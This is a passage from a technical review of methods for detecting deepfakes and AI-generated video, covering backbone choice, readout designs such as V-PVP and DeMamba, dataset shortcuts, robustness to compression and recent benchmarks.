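Only the three GenD rows are close to a controlled comparison. Effort was tested on the same videos, but with its own face cropping and released weights. Celeb-DF v2 is the best column for comparing the other detectors, though small differences there mean little. The validation set used to tune GenD included clips from the related Celeb-DF++, which may have slightly raised its scores there.

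The DFDC column is less reliable. Zheng and colleagues label their test set as the preview edition, but Yermakov and colleagues list FTCN's score alongside results on the full dataset. Scores can differ widely between the two editions. For example, FakeSTormer scored 90.0% on the preview and 74.6% on the full set. Yermakov and colleagues also left out 296 of their 5,000 DFDC videos because face detection failed.

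AltFreezing scores about 5 points lower than GenD on Celeb-DF v2, but it trained 27 million parameters from scratch, while GenD started with an encoder eleven times as large that had already been trained on a huge collection of images. The gap therefore doesn't show that convolution is worse.

Scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, and the three datasets in the table date from 2019 and 2020. Some newer datasets, but not all, are harder for the same detectors. On DeepSpeak v2, from 2025, the GenD versions scored 77.7% to 79.4% and Effort scored 64.4%. On IDForge, from 2024, all four scored 96% or more, well above their DFDC results. Training only on recent fakes is not enough either. When Yermakov and colleagues trained on DeepSpeak v2, the detector did well on that dataset but poorly on several older ones.

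### Recent talking heads

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older detectors on five-second clips from recent reenactment, face-swap and talking-head software. The detectors work mainly on single frames, and none of them appears in the table above. Their average AUCs ranged from 49.7% to 72.5%. On AniFaceDiff, a diffusion-based method, the ten averaged 48.7%, about the same as guessing. They averaged 57.7% on a group of clips from DreamTalk, Diffused Heads, VASA-1 and SyncTalk. The first three of these also use diffusion.

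Hasan and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that diffusion-based fakes are inherently harder to detect, because diffusion training brings the output closer to real data. FADM uses diffusion, as AniFaceDiff does, yet the detectors averaged 75.8% on it, their highest score on any of the seven groups. Specific features of AniFaceDiff may matter more than diffusion in general.

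These scores are also imprecise. Each is based on 40 fakes and 40 real clips, and those are 20 different videos at two resolutions. For an AUC near 50%, the margin of error is at least 13 points either way, so most differences between individual detectors could be due to chance.

Human viewers reached an average AUC of 93.1%, and 99.4% on AniFaceDiff. The study averaged about 17 ratings per clip, which cancels many individual mistakes, so a typical person may be less accurate. Still, the AniFaceDiff clips evidently contained visible faults that the detectors missed. People watched the clips in motion, so some of those faults may have been in the movement, where a video backbone would have a better chance of detecting them.

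Two benchmarks suggest that detectors of talking heads often rely on the wrong evidence. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), which removed more than 60% of its candidate clips because they had noticeable faults, found that detectors tended to focus on the background instead of the face. The background can be legitimate evidence if the software generated it too, but it can also reflect how the dataset was assembled. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) found signs that detectors used the person's identity as a shortcut.

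The results in *FairTalking-Bench* are more encouraging for pretrained encoders, which improved detection across generators. Orthogonal subspace decomposition, the method behind Effort, also tended to help with unfamiliar fakes. Clips from generators based on flow matching, a relative of diffusion, were hard to detect but useful for training. These results support trying a lightly tuned image encoder on talking heads, but they don't show that one would beat a good video network.

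### Do the families rank as they do on generated video?

Results on faces and on generated video agree only partly. Lightly tuned image encoders have the best recent scores on faces, and Effort also came first on AIGVDBench's closed-source generators. But I3D beat Effort on both benchmarks of generated video when Cui and colleagues retrained the two models. Cropping may explain some of the difference, since it gives an image encoder a large, aligned view of the forged area, whereas in generated video the evidence can be anywhere in the frame.

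The ranking of convolution and attention also reverses between tests. TimeSformer beat the 3D ResNet by about 6 points in Nguyen and colleagues' test on faces, but it was about 7 points behind I3D in Cui and colleagues' retraining on AIGVDBench. The two tests used different 3D networks and training methods, so the type of fake may not be the only cause of the reversal.

The face results are too incomplete to rank the three families. MARLIN and VideoMAE have scores only within FF++, the successful CLIP detectors mostly work one frame at a time, and X-CLIP is missing from these comparisons. VideoMAE's good results on some generated videos are therefore no reason to expect it to beat AltFreezing or GenD on a face swap.

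## Attaching a classifier and deciding what to train

In Cui and colleagues' tests, VideoMAE outperformed I3D when both were frozen but did worse than I3D after fine-tuning. What a developer trains can therefore matter as much as the backbone, and so can the readout. On AIGVDBench, a new readout raised VideoMAE's AUC by 5 to 9 points with the same backbone and training clips.

### What average pooling discards

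VideoMAE turns a 16-frame clip into 1,568 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, but a classifier needs a single vector. Average pooling takes the mean of each feature over all patches and time steps. A class token, as in CLIP, collects a weighted average through attention, with weights that add up to 1. Both suit action recognition, where the label doesn't depend on where a tennis player is in the frame or whether the background shimmers.

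Cui and colleagues argue that both discard the evidence a detector needs. Suppose a feature rises by 3 in one patch between two time steps and falls by 3 in another. The average change is (3 − 3)/2 = 0, as if nothing had happened, but the average absolute change is (3 + 3)/2 = 3. To put this generally, let zₜ(p) be the token of patch p at time step t, and let its change be

vₜ(p) = zₜ₊₁(p) − zₜ(p)

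For each feature and P patches,

(1/P) Σₚ |vₜ(p)| ≥ |(1/P) Σₚ vₜ(p)|

with equality only if no two patches change in opposite directions. Averaging over time can cancel a flicker in the same way.

Pooling also hides whether patches change together. Fully recording how 196 patches vary with one another takes a table of 196 × 196 = 38,416 numbers, which a vector of 768 numbers can't hold in general. This matters because Cui and colleagues found that patches change more uniformly in generated clips than in real ones.

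The inequality shows that pooling shrinks the changes, but the lost part may not help to detect fakes, since averaging also cancels camera noise. Pooling also averages features rather than pixels, so a fine-tuned backbone could learn a feature that grows whenever a patch flickers in either direction, and that feature would survive averaging. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a different readout helps.

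### Two streams instead of one average

Cui and colleagues' readout is called V-PVP, for velocity-gated patch velocity profiling ("velocity" is their name for the change vₜ(p)). Its gated stream gives each patch a score that depends on the patch's token and on the size of its change, and turns the scores into weights:

sₜ(p) = MLP([zₜ(p), ‖vₜ(p)‖])

αₜ(p) = exp(sₜ(p)) / Σ_q exp(sₜ(q))

z̃ₜ = Σₚ αₜ(p) zₜ(p)

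Here, MLP means a small two-layer network. If one patch scores 5 points higher than each of the other 195, it gets 43% of the weight, compared with 0.5% under average pooling.

The change stream averages absolute changes, feature by feature, so that opposite changes can't cancel:

rₜ = (1/P) Σₚ |vₜ(p)|

Linear layers shrink each of the two vectors to 128 numbers and join them. A convolution then compares three neighbouring time steps, and the readout averages the result over time and outputs a score. The readout has 492,674 weights, about 0.6% of the number in the backbone, and adds less than 0.1% to the computation per clip.

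Cui and colleagues tested the readout with VideoMAE frozen, fully fine-tuned, and tuned with LoRA. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. At rank 8, the setting they used, a 768 × 768 matrix needs 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. These are the average AUCs on AIGVDBench's 20 open-source test sets:

| VideoMAE | Trainable weights with V-PVP | Standard readout | V-PVP |
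|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.5M | 89.8 | 95.3 |
| LoRA | 1M | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 87M | 88.3 | 97.2 |

With the standard readout, training the backbone slightly lowered the score. With V-PVP, full fine-tuning added 2 points and LoRA added nothing. V-PVP also helped the other transformers tested. UniFormerV2 reached 93.6% with its weights frozen, compared with less than 80% when they were tuned.

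The gains were smaller on convolutional networks. V-PVP raised frozen I3D from 83.6% to 86.5% and frozen SlowFast from 82.4% to 85.1%. I3D's last layer has only 49 positions, and its convolutions have already mixed neighbouring areas. Fully fine-tuning I3D with the standard readout raised its score much more, to 92.9%. Cui and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on the readout instead of the backbone, but that advice fits VideoMAE better than I3D.

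### Which part of V-PVP helps

The ablations used frozen VideoMAE and a fixed five passes over the training data. The scores are mean AUCs over four runs:

| Readout | AUC |
|---|---|
| Change stream only | 79.1 |
| Average pooling and change stream | 90.2 |
| Small network on the raw patch tokens | 91.7 |
| Both streams, with the size of the change withheld from the scorer | 92.1 |
| Gated stream only | 93.1 |
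| Both streams | 94.3 |

Cancellation is the most intuitive part of the argument but seems to matter least. Adding absolute changes to average pooling gave 90.2%, about the same as the standard readout's 89.8% after longer training. The gated stream alone did much better, although it is also a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. Cui and colleagues' proof that such averages lose the relations between patches therefore applies to it too. They answer that its weights preserve some of that information. A simpler explanation is that the weights are learned from real and fake clips, so the patches most useful for telling them apart count more.

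Giving the scorer the size of each patch's change as an input added 2.3 points. The scores without this input had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A more flexible model, a 2D convolution over the map of change sizes, didn't help. It fitted the training clips almost perfectly but reached only 68.6% on the test.

Cui and colleagues note that a generator could add artificial jitter to imitate real footage, that measurements are unreliable for clips with fewer than four time steps, and that frozen features may be too weak for footage unlike the pretraining videos. In their examples of failures, V-PVP classified a fake with smooth, camera-like motion as real and a real clip with almost no motion as fake. The second error would be a concern for footage from fixed security cameras.

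The evidence for V-PVP also calls for caution because it comes from one team testing its own method on two benchmarks. The team used AIGVDBench's test clips both to measure the differences that motivate V-PVP and to report its main result. GenVidBench is the cleaner test, and V-PVP's lead there is small. It scored 93.8%, against 93.0% for a fine-tuned SlowFast and 92.8% for both I3D and the image detector DDA. It still beat a fine-tuned VideoMAE with the standard readout by 5 points.

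### Patch changes when frames come in pairs

VideoMAE merges frames in pairs, so it outputs eight time steps for a 16-frame clip. That gives seven changes, each between one pair of frames and the next, rather than the 15 frame-to-frame changes that Cui and colleagues' description implies. Successive pairs start 0.32 seconds apart if the clip contains every fourth frame of a 25-frame-per-second video, and 0.08 seconds apart if it contains consecutive frames.

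Copying each token would give 16 time steps, but every other change between consecutive steps would be zero. Feeding in every frame twice would also give 16, but it would double the number of tokens and leave no difference between the two frames in each pair. The published code should show which version produced the results.

Flicker that alternates on every frame disappears from these changes. A developer could recover it by running VideoMAE again on a clip that starts one frame later, which doubles the computation. If the merging layer subtracts the two frames it combines, a value of 6 in one pass becomes −6 in the other, so comparing the passes would reveal the flicker.

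As with the heat maps in *VGMShield*, a large change in one patch's token doesn't prove that the fault is in that patch.

### DeMamba: scanning regions through time

DeMamba, the module that Chen and colleagues built for CLIP and X-CLIP, also works on patch tokens before they are averaged. It divides the grid of tokens into s × s zones. With s = 2, a 14 × 14 grid becomes four zones of 7 × 7. Within a zone, it reads the tokens along a path that always moves to a neighbouring patch, then continues with the next frame. A Mamba layer processes this sequence with a running memory h:

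hₙ = Ā hₙ₋₁ + B̄ xₙ

yₙ = C hₙ

Here xₙ is the nth token and yₙ is the output. Ā controls how quickly old information fades, B̄ controls what enters the memory, and C controls what the layer reads out. Mamba adjusts these to the current token, so it can retain some tokens and ignore others. In a 7 × 7 zone, the same patch position recurs every 49 tokens, so the memory has to last at least that long to compare it across frames. DeMamba averages the output of each zone and passes these averages to the classifier, along with the average of the whole clip.

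On GenVideo, DeMamba raised fine-tuned X-CLIP's average precision from 0.868 to 0.971. This is close to a best case:

| Backbone and training generators | Without DeMamba | With DeMamba |
|---|---|---|
| X-CLIP, fine-tuned, all ten | 0.868 | 0.971 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned, all ten | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| X-CLIP, fine-tuned, Pika only | 0.783 | 0.817 |
| X-CLIP, fine-tuned, SEINE only | 0.888 | 0.894 |
| X-CLIP, frozen, all ten | 0.613 | 0.764 |
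| CLIP, frozen, all ten | 0.448 | 0.800 |

The 56 Sora clips account for almost 3 of the 10 points that X-CLIP gained with all ten generators. The gains with frozen backbones are less certain because the plain classifiers may not have learned enough.

Dividing the frame into zones contributes little. By Chen and colleagues' formula, s = 1 leaves the frame whole, and that setting already scored 0.964. Very small zones (s = 14) lowered the score to 0.929. Replacing the neighbour-to-neighbour path with ordinary row-by-row reading gave 0.935, a surprisingly large drop. However, the results for Sora and HotShot are identical to four decimals under both reading orders, which may be a copying error.

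Adding DeMamba to X-CLIP increased training time on eight A100 GPUs from 11.5 to 15.1 hours and barely affected inference time. When Cui and colleagues retrained DeMamba, it reached an AUC of 93.1% on AIGVDBench and 90.0% on GenVidBench. V-PVP on frozen VideoMAE scored 2 points higher on AIGVDBench and 4 points higher on GenVidBench.

### Amplifying noise in the input

A developer can also change the pixels that go into the backbone. *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* keeps only the three lowest bits of each pixel value, which is the remainder after dividing by 8, and stretches the range 0–7 to 0–255. A flicker between 103 and 97 becomes a flicker between 7 and 1, which is then stretched to 255 and 36. But a rise from 103 to 104 becomes a drop from 7 to 0, so the method also turns smooth gradients into stripes.

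It then picks the 16 × 16 patch with the strongest differences between neighbouring pixels, cuts out the same patch from all 16 frames and enlarges it to 224 × 224. An ordinary video network learns from these enlarged patches. The paper reports accuracy for each generator in GenVidBench. Weighting the four generators equally gives these balanced accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary frames | Amplified noise |
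|---|---|---|
| I3D | 64.0 | 91.4 |
| SlowFast | 60.5 | 89.3 |
| TimeSformer | 72.1 | 50.9 |

The method greatly improved both convolutional networks but reduced TimeSformer to chance performance. TimeSformer caught nearly all the fakes but labelled only 3% of the real clips correctly. Some of the gain for I3D may also come from a better-placed threshold, since a fine-tuned I3D can rank these clips well without amplification.

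The method is sensitive to its settings, with an overall accuracy of 44.4% at two bits, 91.9% at three and 85.9% at four. These comparisons used the test clips, so the best result is probably too high. On a separate dataset, HardGVD, the full method reached only 70.0%, compared with 50.8% for plain I3D. Omitting the patch step lowered accuracy by 1 point there but by 39 points on GenVidBench.

Compression also easily damages the lowest bits. Strong H.264 compression reduced accuracy on GenVidBench to 74.2% and cut the share of real clips labelled correctly from 90.8% to 62.6%. Training results are also unstable, according to the paper.

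### CAM-VFD: combining CLIP and VideoMAE

In *CAM-VFD*, Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues (2026) combine three frozen networks: CLIP for appearance, VideoMAE for motion, and MiDaS, which estimates how far each part of a frame is from the camera. They reason that a fake's appearance, motion and depth may each look plausible even when the motion or depth doesn't fit the appearance. One attention block takes its queries from CLIP's features and its keys and values from VideoMAE's. A parallel block uses depth features in place of VideoMAE's. A classifier receives the average of each block's output and the average of CLIP's own features.

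Trained on GenVidBench's usual four generators, CAM-VFD averaged 95.3% accuracy over the four unseen generators and a new collection of real clips, 12 points above MViTv2, the best earlier network. On GenVideo, after training on Pika alone, CAM-VFD reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for DeMamba. The AUC scores were closer, at 96.6% for CAM-VFD, 93.9% for DeMamba and 96.1% for another detector, NSG-VD.

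The queries probably don't work as described. The printed formulas average VideoMAE's output into a single vector before the attention step. With only one key, the attention weight is always 1 whatever the query, so CLIP's features would have no influence on the block's output. The code may keep several vectors, but the formulas don't support the explanation that CLIP's features query the motion evidence.

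Elkhodary and colleagues report better accuracy with CLIP as the query (99.9%) than with motion as the query (97.2%) or with simple concatenation (90.0%). VideoMAE alone reached 93.0% and CLIP alone 86.0%. All these ablations used the same generator for training and testing, so they don't show which design works best on new generators. The team also measured the mismatch between appearance and the other features directly. On this measure, real and fake clips differed by 0.68 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUC of about 68% if both groups were normally distributed, so much of the detector's performance must come from something other than this mismatch.

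CAM-VFD has to run all three networks on every clip, although it trains only the layers that combine them. It was weakest on nearly still scenes, where VideoMAE has little motion to use.

### Frame count and sampling rate

If a detector takes every gth frame of a video with f frames per second, T frames span (T − 1)g/f seconds. The fastest alternation these frames can represent is f/(2g) cycles per second. At 25 frames per second, taking every fourth frame instead of every frame makes the span four times as long but lowers this limit from 12.5 to about 3 cycles per second.

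Using more frames eases this tradeoff but takes more computation. In Elkhodary and colleagues' test on a known generator, accuracy rose from 90.0% with eight frames to 99.9% with sixteen, and using 32 added almost nothing. FTCN also gained most between eight and sixteen frames. Doubling VideoMAE's frames quadruples its attention pairs, whereas scoring two separate 16-frame windows only doubles the computation. One window can use closely spaced frames while the other covers a longer period.

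Frame sampling can also create a shortcut. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 250 frames for real clips in GenVidBench and 16 for generated ones. CAM-VFD takes separate groups of six, five and five frames from long videos, takes two groups of eight from medium ones, and repeats frames in very short ones. Most real clips in GenVidBench would therefore contain two jumps that most fakes lack, and VideoMAE could learn to recognise them. Elkhodary and colleagues' 99.5% accuracy on real clips doesn't prove that it did, but it would be worth rerunning the experiment with the same sampling pattern for every clip.

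V-PVP may have a related problem because it measures how much patches change. In Cakiroglu and colleagues' sample of AIGVDBench, the median real clip had 158 frames at 30 per second, and the median generated clip had 33 at 24 per second. Sixteen frames spread over the whole clip would be about 0.33 seconds apart in the real clip and 0.09 seconds apart in the generated one, an imbalance like the one in GenVideo. Cui and colleagues say their clips have a fixed temporal length, which would avoid the problem if they mean a fixed number of seconds.

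Repeated frames have distorted other detectors' results. ReStraV, which measures how straight a video's path through feature space is, repeats frames when a clip has fewer than 12 per second. In GenVidBench, this mostly affects the fakes. When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted every clip to 8 frames per second, real clips got repeats too, and ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports a similar effect for D3. Thinning real clips to 3 frames per second and filling the gaps with copies raised D3's score by at least 0.05. Treating the generated clips the same way lowered the score to 0.785, 0.060 below its starting value.

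A fair test of sampling rate applies the same change to real and generated clips. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) lowers the rate for all its test clips, and for the real clips used for calibration, from 8 frames per second to 4, 2.67 and 2.

### A training procedure

The main options differ in cost as well as accuracy:

| Option | What trains | Main cost |
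|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, average pooling | As few as 769 weights | One backbone pass per clip; stored vectors for 100,000 clips take about 0.15 GB |
| Frozen VideoMAE, V-PVP | 0.5M weights | 3 to 8 hours on one A100 GPU; stored tokens for 100,000 clips take about 240 GB |
| LoRA | About 1M weights with V-PVP | Every training step has to run through the backbone and back |
| Full fine-tuning | 87M weights for VideoMAE | As for LoRA, with more memory and a full copy of the backbone for each detector |
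| DeMamba on fine-tuned X-CLIP | Backbone and module | About 30% more training time than X-CLIP alone |
| Noise amplification | The whole video network | Little extra computation, but most of the frame is lost |
| CAM-VFD | Only the layers that combine features | Three backbones for every clip |

The storage figures assume two bytes per number and no random changes to the clips during training. A sensible order of work is:

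1. Set aside two groups of generators before training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Keep related models together. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) reports a separate result for 18 test sets with no relatives among the training generators. Validation clips from the training generators are a poor guide: in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a study of still images, validation AUC was close to its maximum for every way of tuning, while results on new generators differed substantially.

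2. Choose a fixed time between frames and a fixed clip length, and apply them to real and fake videos alike. Compare a dense window with a wide one. For VideoMAE, use at least eight frames with V-PVP, since pairing leaves only four time steps.

3. Freeze the backbone and train the standard readout. This gives a cheap baseline and shows whether the pretrained features are of any use on the unseen generators.

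4. Keep the backbone frozen and change the readout. V-PVP is a good candidate for VideoMAE and UniFormerV2, and DeMamba for X-CLIP. Include a version of V-PVP that ignores patch changes, to check whether measuring them helps. Run each version several times, and prefer the simpler one if the gain on unseen generators is no larger than the variation between runs.

5. Try LoRA and full fine-tuning with the best readout, starting at a lower learning rate than the readout used. I3D and SlowFast have the most to gain here. LoRA is no guarantee of a good result: in *VAE Rhythm* (2026), a plain LoRA version of DINOv3 scored 68.9 on 20 open-source generators and 81.2 on 11 closed-source ones. Keep the tuned weights only if they improve detection of the generators set aside for choosing settings.

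6. Add amplified noise or another backbone only if the detector still misses a particular kind of fake. Compare the combination with the best single backbone given the same frames and a similar amount of tuning, then run the final test once on the generators that have played no part in any of these choices.

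## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector can do well on videos from unseen generators by using shortcuts, and the clip in a real case may look very different from the test clips. Before relying on a detector, users need to know whether it uses shortcuts, how well it handles damaged copies and videos from current generators, and how often it flags real videos as fake.

### Finding shortcuts

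A quick first check is to train a small classifier on each file's codec, resolution, frame rate and duration, without using any pixels. If that classifier separates real from fake videos, the dataset contains shortcuts that a video network might also learn. The GenVideo figures in this table come from Chen and colleagues, except for the caption result, which comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Property | Example | Control |
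|---|---|---|
| Codec | In the Diffusion Video Forensics dataset, real clips use MPEG-4 Part 2 and most fakes use H.264 | Encode all clips with one codec, over the same range of quality settings |
| Resolution | In GenVideo's training set, real Kinetics clips measure 224–340 pixels, while half the generators produce 1,024 × 576 | Resize all clips to one size, then vary it at random |
| Frame rate | Nine of GenVideo's ten training generators produce 8 frames per second | Bring all clips to one rate by dropping frames, without copying any |
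| Duration | GenVideo's training fakes last two to six seconds, its real clips five to ten | Cut real and fake clips to the same spread of lengths |
| Content | Captions alone give an AUC of 92.8% on GenVideo | Make each fake from a real clip's caption or first frame |

The codec example comes from *Seeing What Matters*, in which Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) tested MM-Det, a detector trained on that dataset. Its balanced accuracy averaged 42.4% over 15 generators, worse than guessing, which they attribute mainly to the codec difference. On two of the generators its AUC was 0%, meaning every fake scored lower than every real clip. Either some property separated the two groups perfectly and the detector associated it with the wrong group, or the scoring failed. Retraining on fakes with matching codecs raised MM-Det's average AUC from 39.7% to 79.7%, but the AUC on those two generators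 stayed at 0%, so the codec can't be the whole explanation.

Even when every clip is encoded with the same codec, real clips from the web may carry traces of earlier compression, because they have usually been compressed already and fakes straight from the generator have not. Pairing real and fake clips by caption still lets the scenes differ in many ways, and pairing them by first frame means the fake begins with a real image.

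The most convincing check changes one suspected shortcut and keeps everything else the same. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with Skyra, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to detect generated video. Skyra receives 16 frames, each labelled with its time in the clip. One version flagged 96.4% of fakes from the generator Wan2.2 when they all lasted about five seconds, but only 33.8% when their lengths varied.

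Liang and colleagues then kept the same 16 frames but replaced the timestamps with frame numbers. Skyra had flagged clips ending at exactly 5.00 seconds 48.6 percentage points more often than other clips. The change reduced that gap to 1.5 points and lowered average balanced accuracy from 68.5% to 54.4%. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds correlated with the real-or-fake label. I3D and VideoMAE receive no timestamps, but repeated frames could give them a similar clue.

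### Training against shortcuts

Three recent methods try to prevent a detector from learning shortcuts. Two of them make fakes out of real clips. Most current generators include an autoencoder, which compresses video and rebuilds it. Passing a real clip through that autoencoder preserves the scene and motion but leaves traces of the rebuilding. Labelling the rebuilt clip fake forces the detector to rely on those traces, since the content no longer helps distinguish real from fake.

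Corvi and colleagues trained on 1,700 real clips, 1,700 fakes that the generator Pyramid Flow made from their captions, and 1,700 rebuilt copies from Pyramid Flow's autoencoder. They also split frames into coarse and fine bands with a Haar wavelet. For two neighbouring pixels a and b, it computes

(a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2

which are a local average and a local difference. Repeating this three times along rows and columns gives 16 bands. In some of the training fakes, they replaced coarse, horizontal or vertical bands with those of the matching real clip. They never replaced the diagonal bands at middle and high frequencies, so the detector had to find evidence there. Their reason is that video compression works in blocks, which leaves strong horizontal and vertical patterns in real and fake clips alike.

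With DINOv2 as the backbone, average balanced accuracy on four newer generators was 71.0% after ordinary training, 88.2% with the rebuilt clips, and 91.8% with both the rebuilt clips and band replacement. Most of the gain came from the rebuilt clips. The next table compares backbones trained with both. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probability of a fake and the actual share of fakes.

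| Backbone | Training | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Fine-tuned | 98.7 | 91.8 | 7.4 |
| CLIP | Fine-tuned | 98.7 | 81.5 | 18.4 |
| Hiera, a video transformer | Fine-tuned | 96.6 | 73.2 | 26.5 |
| CLIP | Frozen | 90.7 | 71.2 | 20.5 |
| DINOv2 | Frozen | 86.1 | 78.8 | 10.1 |

The only video backbone did worse than both fine-tuned image backbones. This may be due more to the training than to video networks themselves, because band replacement works on single frames and Corvi and colleagues didn't design it to bring out faults that appear across frames.

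Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *G2VD*, use 14 autoencoders and pick one at random for each training batch, so that the detector can't simply memorise one autoencoder's traces. They then make the rebuilt clip X_rebuilt resemble its original X_real more closely. First they give it the original's strength at high frequencies, and then they mix the two:

X_new = λ X_real + (1 − λ) X_rebuilt, with λ between 0 and 0.5

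A second part of the method trains two small networks on the backbone's features. The first learns to classify X_new as fake and the second learns to classify it as real, while a penalty discourages them from relying on the same information. Only the first network is needed for detection.

On the smaller GenVidBench, using a tenth of the training data, G2VD raised accuracy from 66.9% to 91.9% with CLIP and from 62.8% to 89.6% with X-CLIP. The new clips alone raised both accuracies to about 86%. Plain VideoMAE scored 56.6%, but Du and colleagues didn't try their method on it.

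Those gains look larger than they are, because four in five test clips are fake. With CLIP, the share of real clips wrongly flagged rose from 6.4% to 20.1%. Balanced accuracy rose from about 77% to 87% and AUC from 84.5% to 94.9%, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is 10 points rather than 25.

The two methods also differ in which frequencies they keep as evidence. G2VD removes differences in strength at high frequencies, while Corvi and colleagues preserve the diagonal ones. Both leave middle frequencies for the detector to learn from, and Corvi and colleagues note that still images from diffusion models differ from natural ones there too.

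*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, from October 2026, takes a different approach called FORGE. It starts from a simple diagnosis. A linear classifier on the features of an ordinary trained detector could name the generator 73.9% of the time, after only five examples from each of ten generators. FORGE disturbs the patch tokens that reveal the generator but matter little to the verdict. Each token gets a priority

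s = s_gen − α s_det

where s_gen and s_det measure how strongly the token affects the naming of the generator and the real-or-fake decision. With α = 0.75, a token with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a priority of 0.3, while one with 0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.625. The method would therefore disturb the latter first, although it reveals less about the generator. It disturbs the top 10% of tokens and trains the detector to give the same verdict with and without the disturbance.

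FORGE raised CLIP's average F1 from 85.6% to 92.6% on 29 held-out test sets, and from 81.9% to 90.5% on the 18 sets whose generators were unrelated to any used in training. Disturbing random tokens gave only 86.0% on all 29 sets, so the choice of tokens matters. FORGE also improved VideoMAE's F1 by about 20%, but plain VideoMAE V2 started at 63.1%, so the improved version probably still trails CLIP.

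All the real clips used for training and testing in this study came from one collection, Vript, so the detector may still have learned what Vript footage looks like. Its false-alarm rate on other footage is unknown. None of the three studies tested its method on I3D or another 3D convolutional network.

### Compression, blur and resizing

Chen and colleagues included a test in GenVideo on clips damaged by low resolution, compression artifacts and Gaussian blur. Such damage matters for the choice of backbone because it affects some kinds of evidence more than others. When Corvi and colleagues compressed clips from the generator Open-Sora Plan, they lost all the periodic traces over time and most of those within frames, though some diagonal traces within frames survived. A video backbone that relies on faint periodic changes between frames could therefore lose more evidence than an image backbone,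 although visible faults such as a morphing hand should survive.

Results vary widely between detectors. They come from different test clips, so the drop in each detector's score is more informative than its final score.

| Detector | Backbone | Damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-Swin, by Mai and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Blur | AUC 99.7 | AUC 99.1 |
| FORGE | CLIP | H.264, from light to stronger compression | AUC 90.1 | AUC 87.7 |
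| Noise amplification | I3D | Strong H.264 | Accuracy 91.9 | Accuracy 74.2 |
| G2VD | CLIP | JPEG at quality 60 | Accuracy 91.9 | Accuracy 62.9 |

FORGE and G2VD both use CLIP, yet one lost about 2 points and the other 29. The training method and the kind of damage evidently matter a great deal, so using CLIP doesn't guarantee that a detector will withstand compression. JPEG is also a poor substitute for a video codec because it compresses each frame separately, without using the relationships between frames.

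A useful test applies the same damage to real and fake clips, at several strengths, and reports errors on each group separately. Damage may cause a detector to miss fakes or to flag real footage because it treats compression as a sign of forgery, and an average over the two groups can hide either failure.

### Current generators and real events

RA-Bench, a benchmark published by Liang and colleagues in August 2026, has 17,886 clips. Its 1,830 real clips show wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. Nine generators, including Seedance 2.0, Kling 3 and Runway Gen-4.5, received the first frame and a description of each real clip. This imitates a forger who takes a real news picture and invents what happened next. All clips have the same H.264 encoding, but the generated ones keep their own resolution and frame rate.

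Seven of the tested detectors produce an ordinary score. The earlier AUCs come from AIGVDBench's LTX image-to-video clips, except ReStraV's, which comes from the VidProM dataset.

| Detector | Backbone or method | Earlier AUC | AUC on RA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | CLIP | 92.9 | 61.1 |
| DeCoF | CLIP, comparing frames | 81.5 | 60.9 |
| ReStraV | DINOv2 | 98.6 | 56.3 |
| NPR | Convolutional image network | 67.6 | 52.2 |
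| CNNSpot | Convolutional image network | 81.4 | 44.4 |
| D3 | Second-order changes, no training on fakes | 77.7 | 43.5 |
| UnivFD | CLIP, frozen | 89.9 | 40.7 |

No detector did well, and the earlier ranking poorly predicted the new one. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the real clips, the seven detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with 5% for a random score.

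The test used published detectors with their original weights, so the results show what a user could expect after downloading one, but not how well the same backbones would do after training on newer fakes. The test didn't include I3D or VideoMAE classifiers.

UnivFD's scores again suggest a shortcut. On Wan2.2 clips made from text alone, its AUC was 16.3%. Its features separated these clips from real ones, but in the wrong direction, so reversing every score would have given 83.7%. When Wan2.2 also received the real first frame, the AUC rose to 32.7%, closer to chance, possibly because the shared frame makes the fake look more like its real partner and weakens whatever difference UnivFD was using. Reversing the scores isn't practical, because a user would need to know the generator in advance.

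The detectors might also have performed poorly because they saw too few closely spaced frames. To check this, Liang and colleagues replaced the eight evenly spaced frames given to five of the detectors with four evenly spaced frames and four consecutive frames around the strongest change. Average AUC rose by only 1 point, so better sampling alone didn't fix the poor results, though networks trained on dense clips might gain more.

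General multimodal models didn't solve the problem either. In tests from June and July 2026, the best of ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, and 54.3% on Seedance 2.0. GPT-5.5 detected fewer than 5% of the fakes. Among the fine-tuned models, Skyra had the timestamp problem and BusterX++ classified nearly every video as real.

Human review is an unreliable backup for such clips. Twenty trained student reviewers recognised 60.3% of the generated clips overall and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also mislabelled 22.8% of real clips as generated. The seven detectors didn't reliably catch the fakes that reviewers missed, averaging an AUC of 47.5% on 633 fakes that five reviewers had all judged real.

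### Copies shared online

Liang and colleagues also simulated the sharing of 150 of the real clips and the 1,350 generated clips paired with them. Every treatment converted the clips to the VP9 codec and back to H.264, and most made other changes first. The middle column averages the results from five set-ups of the fine-tuned language models: two versions of Skyra, each with two kinds of frame label, and BusterX++.

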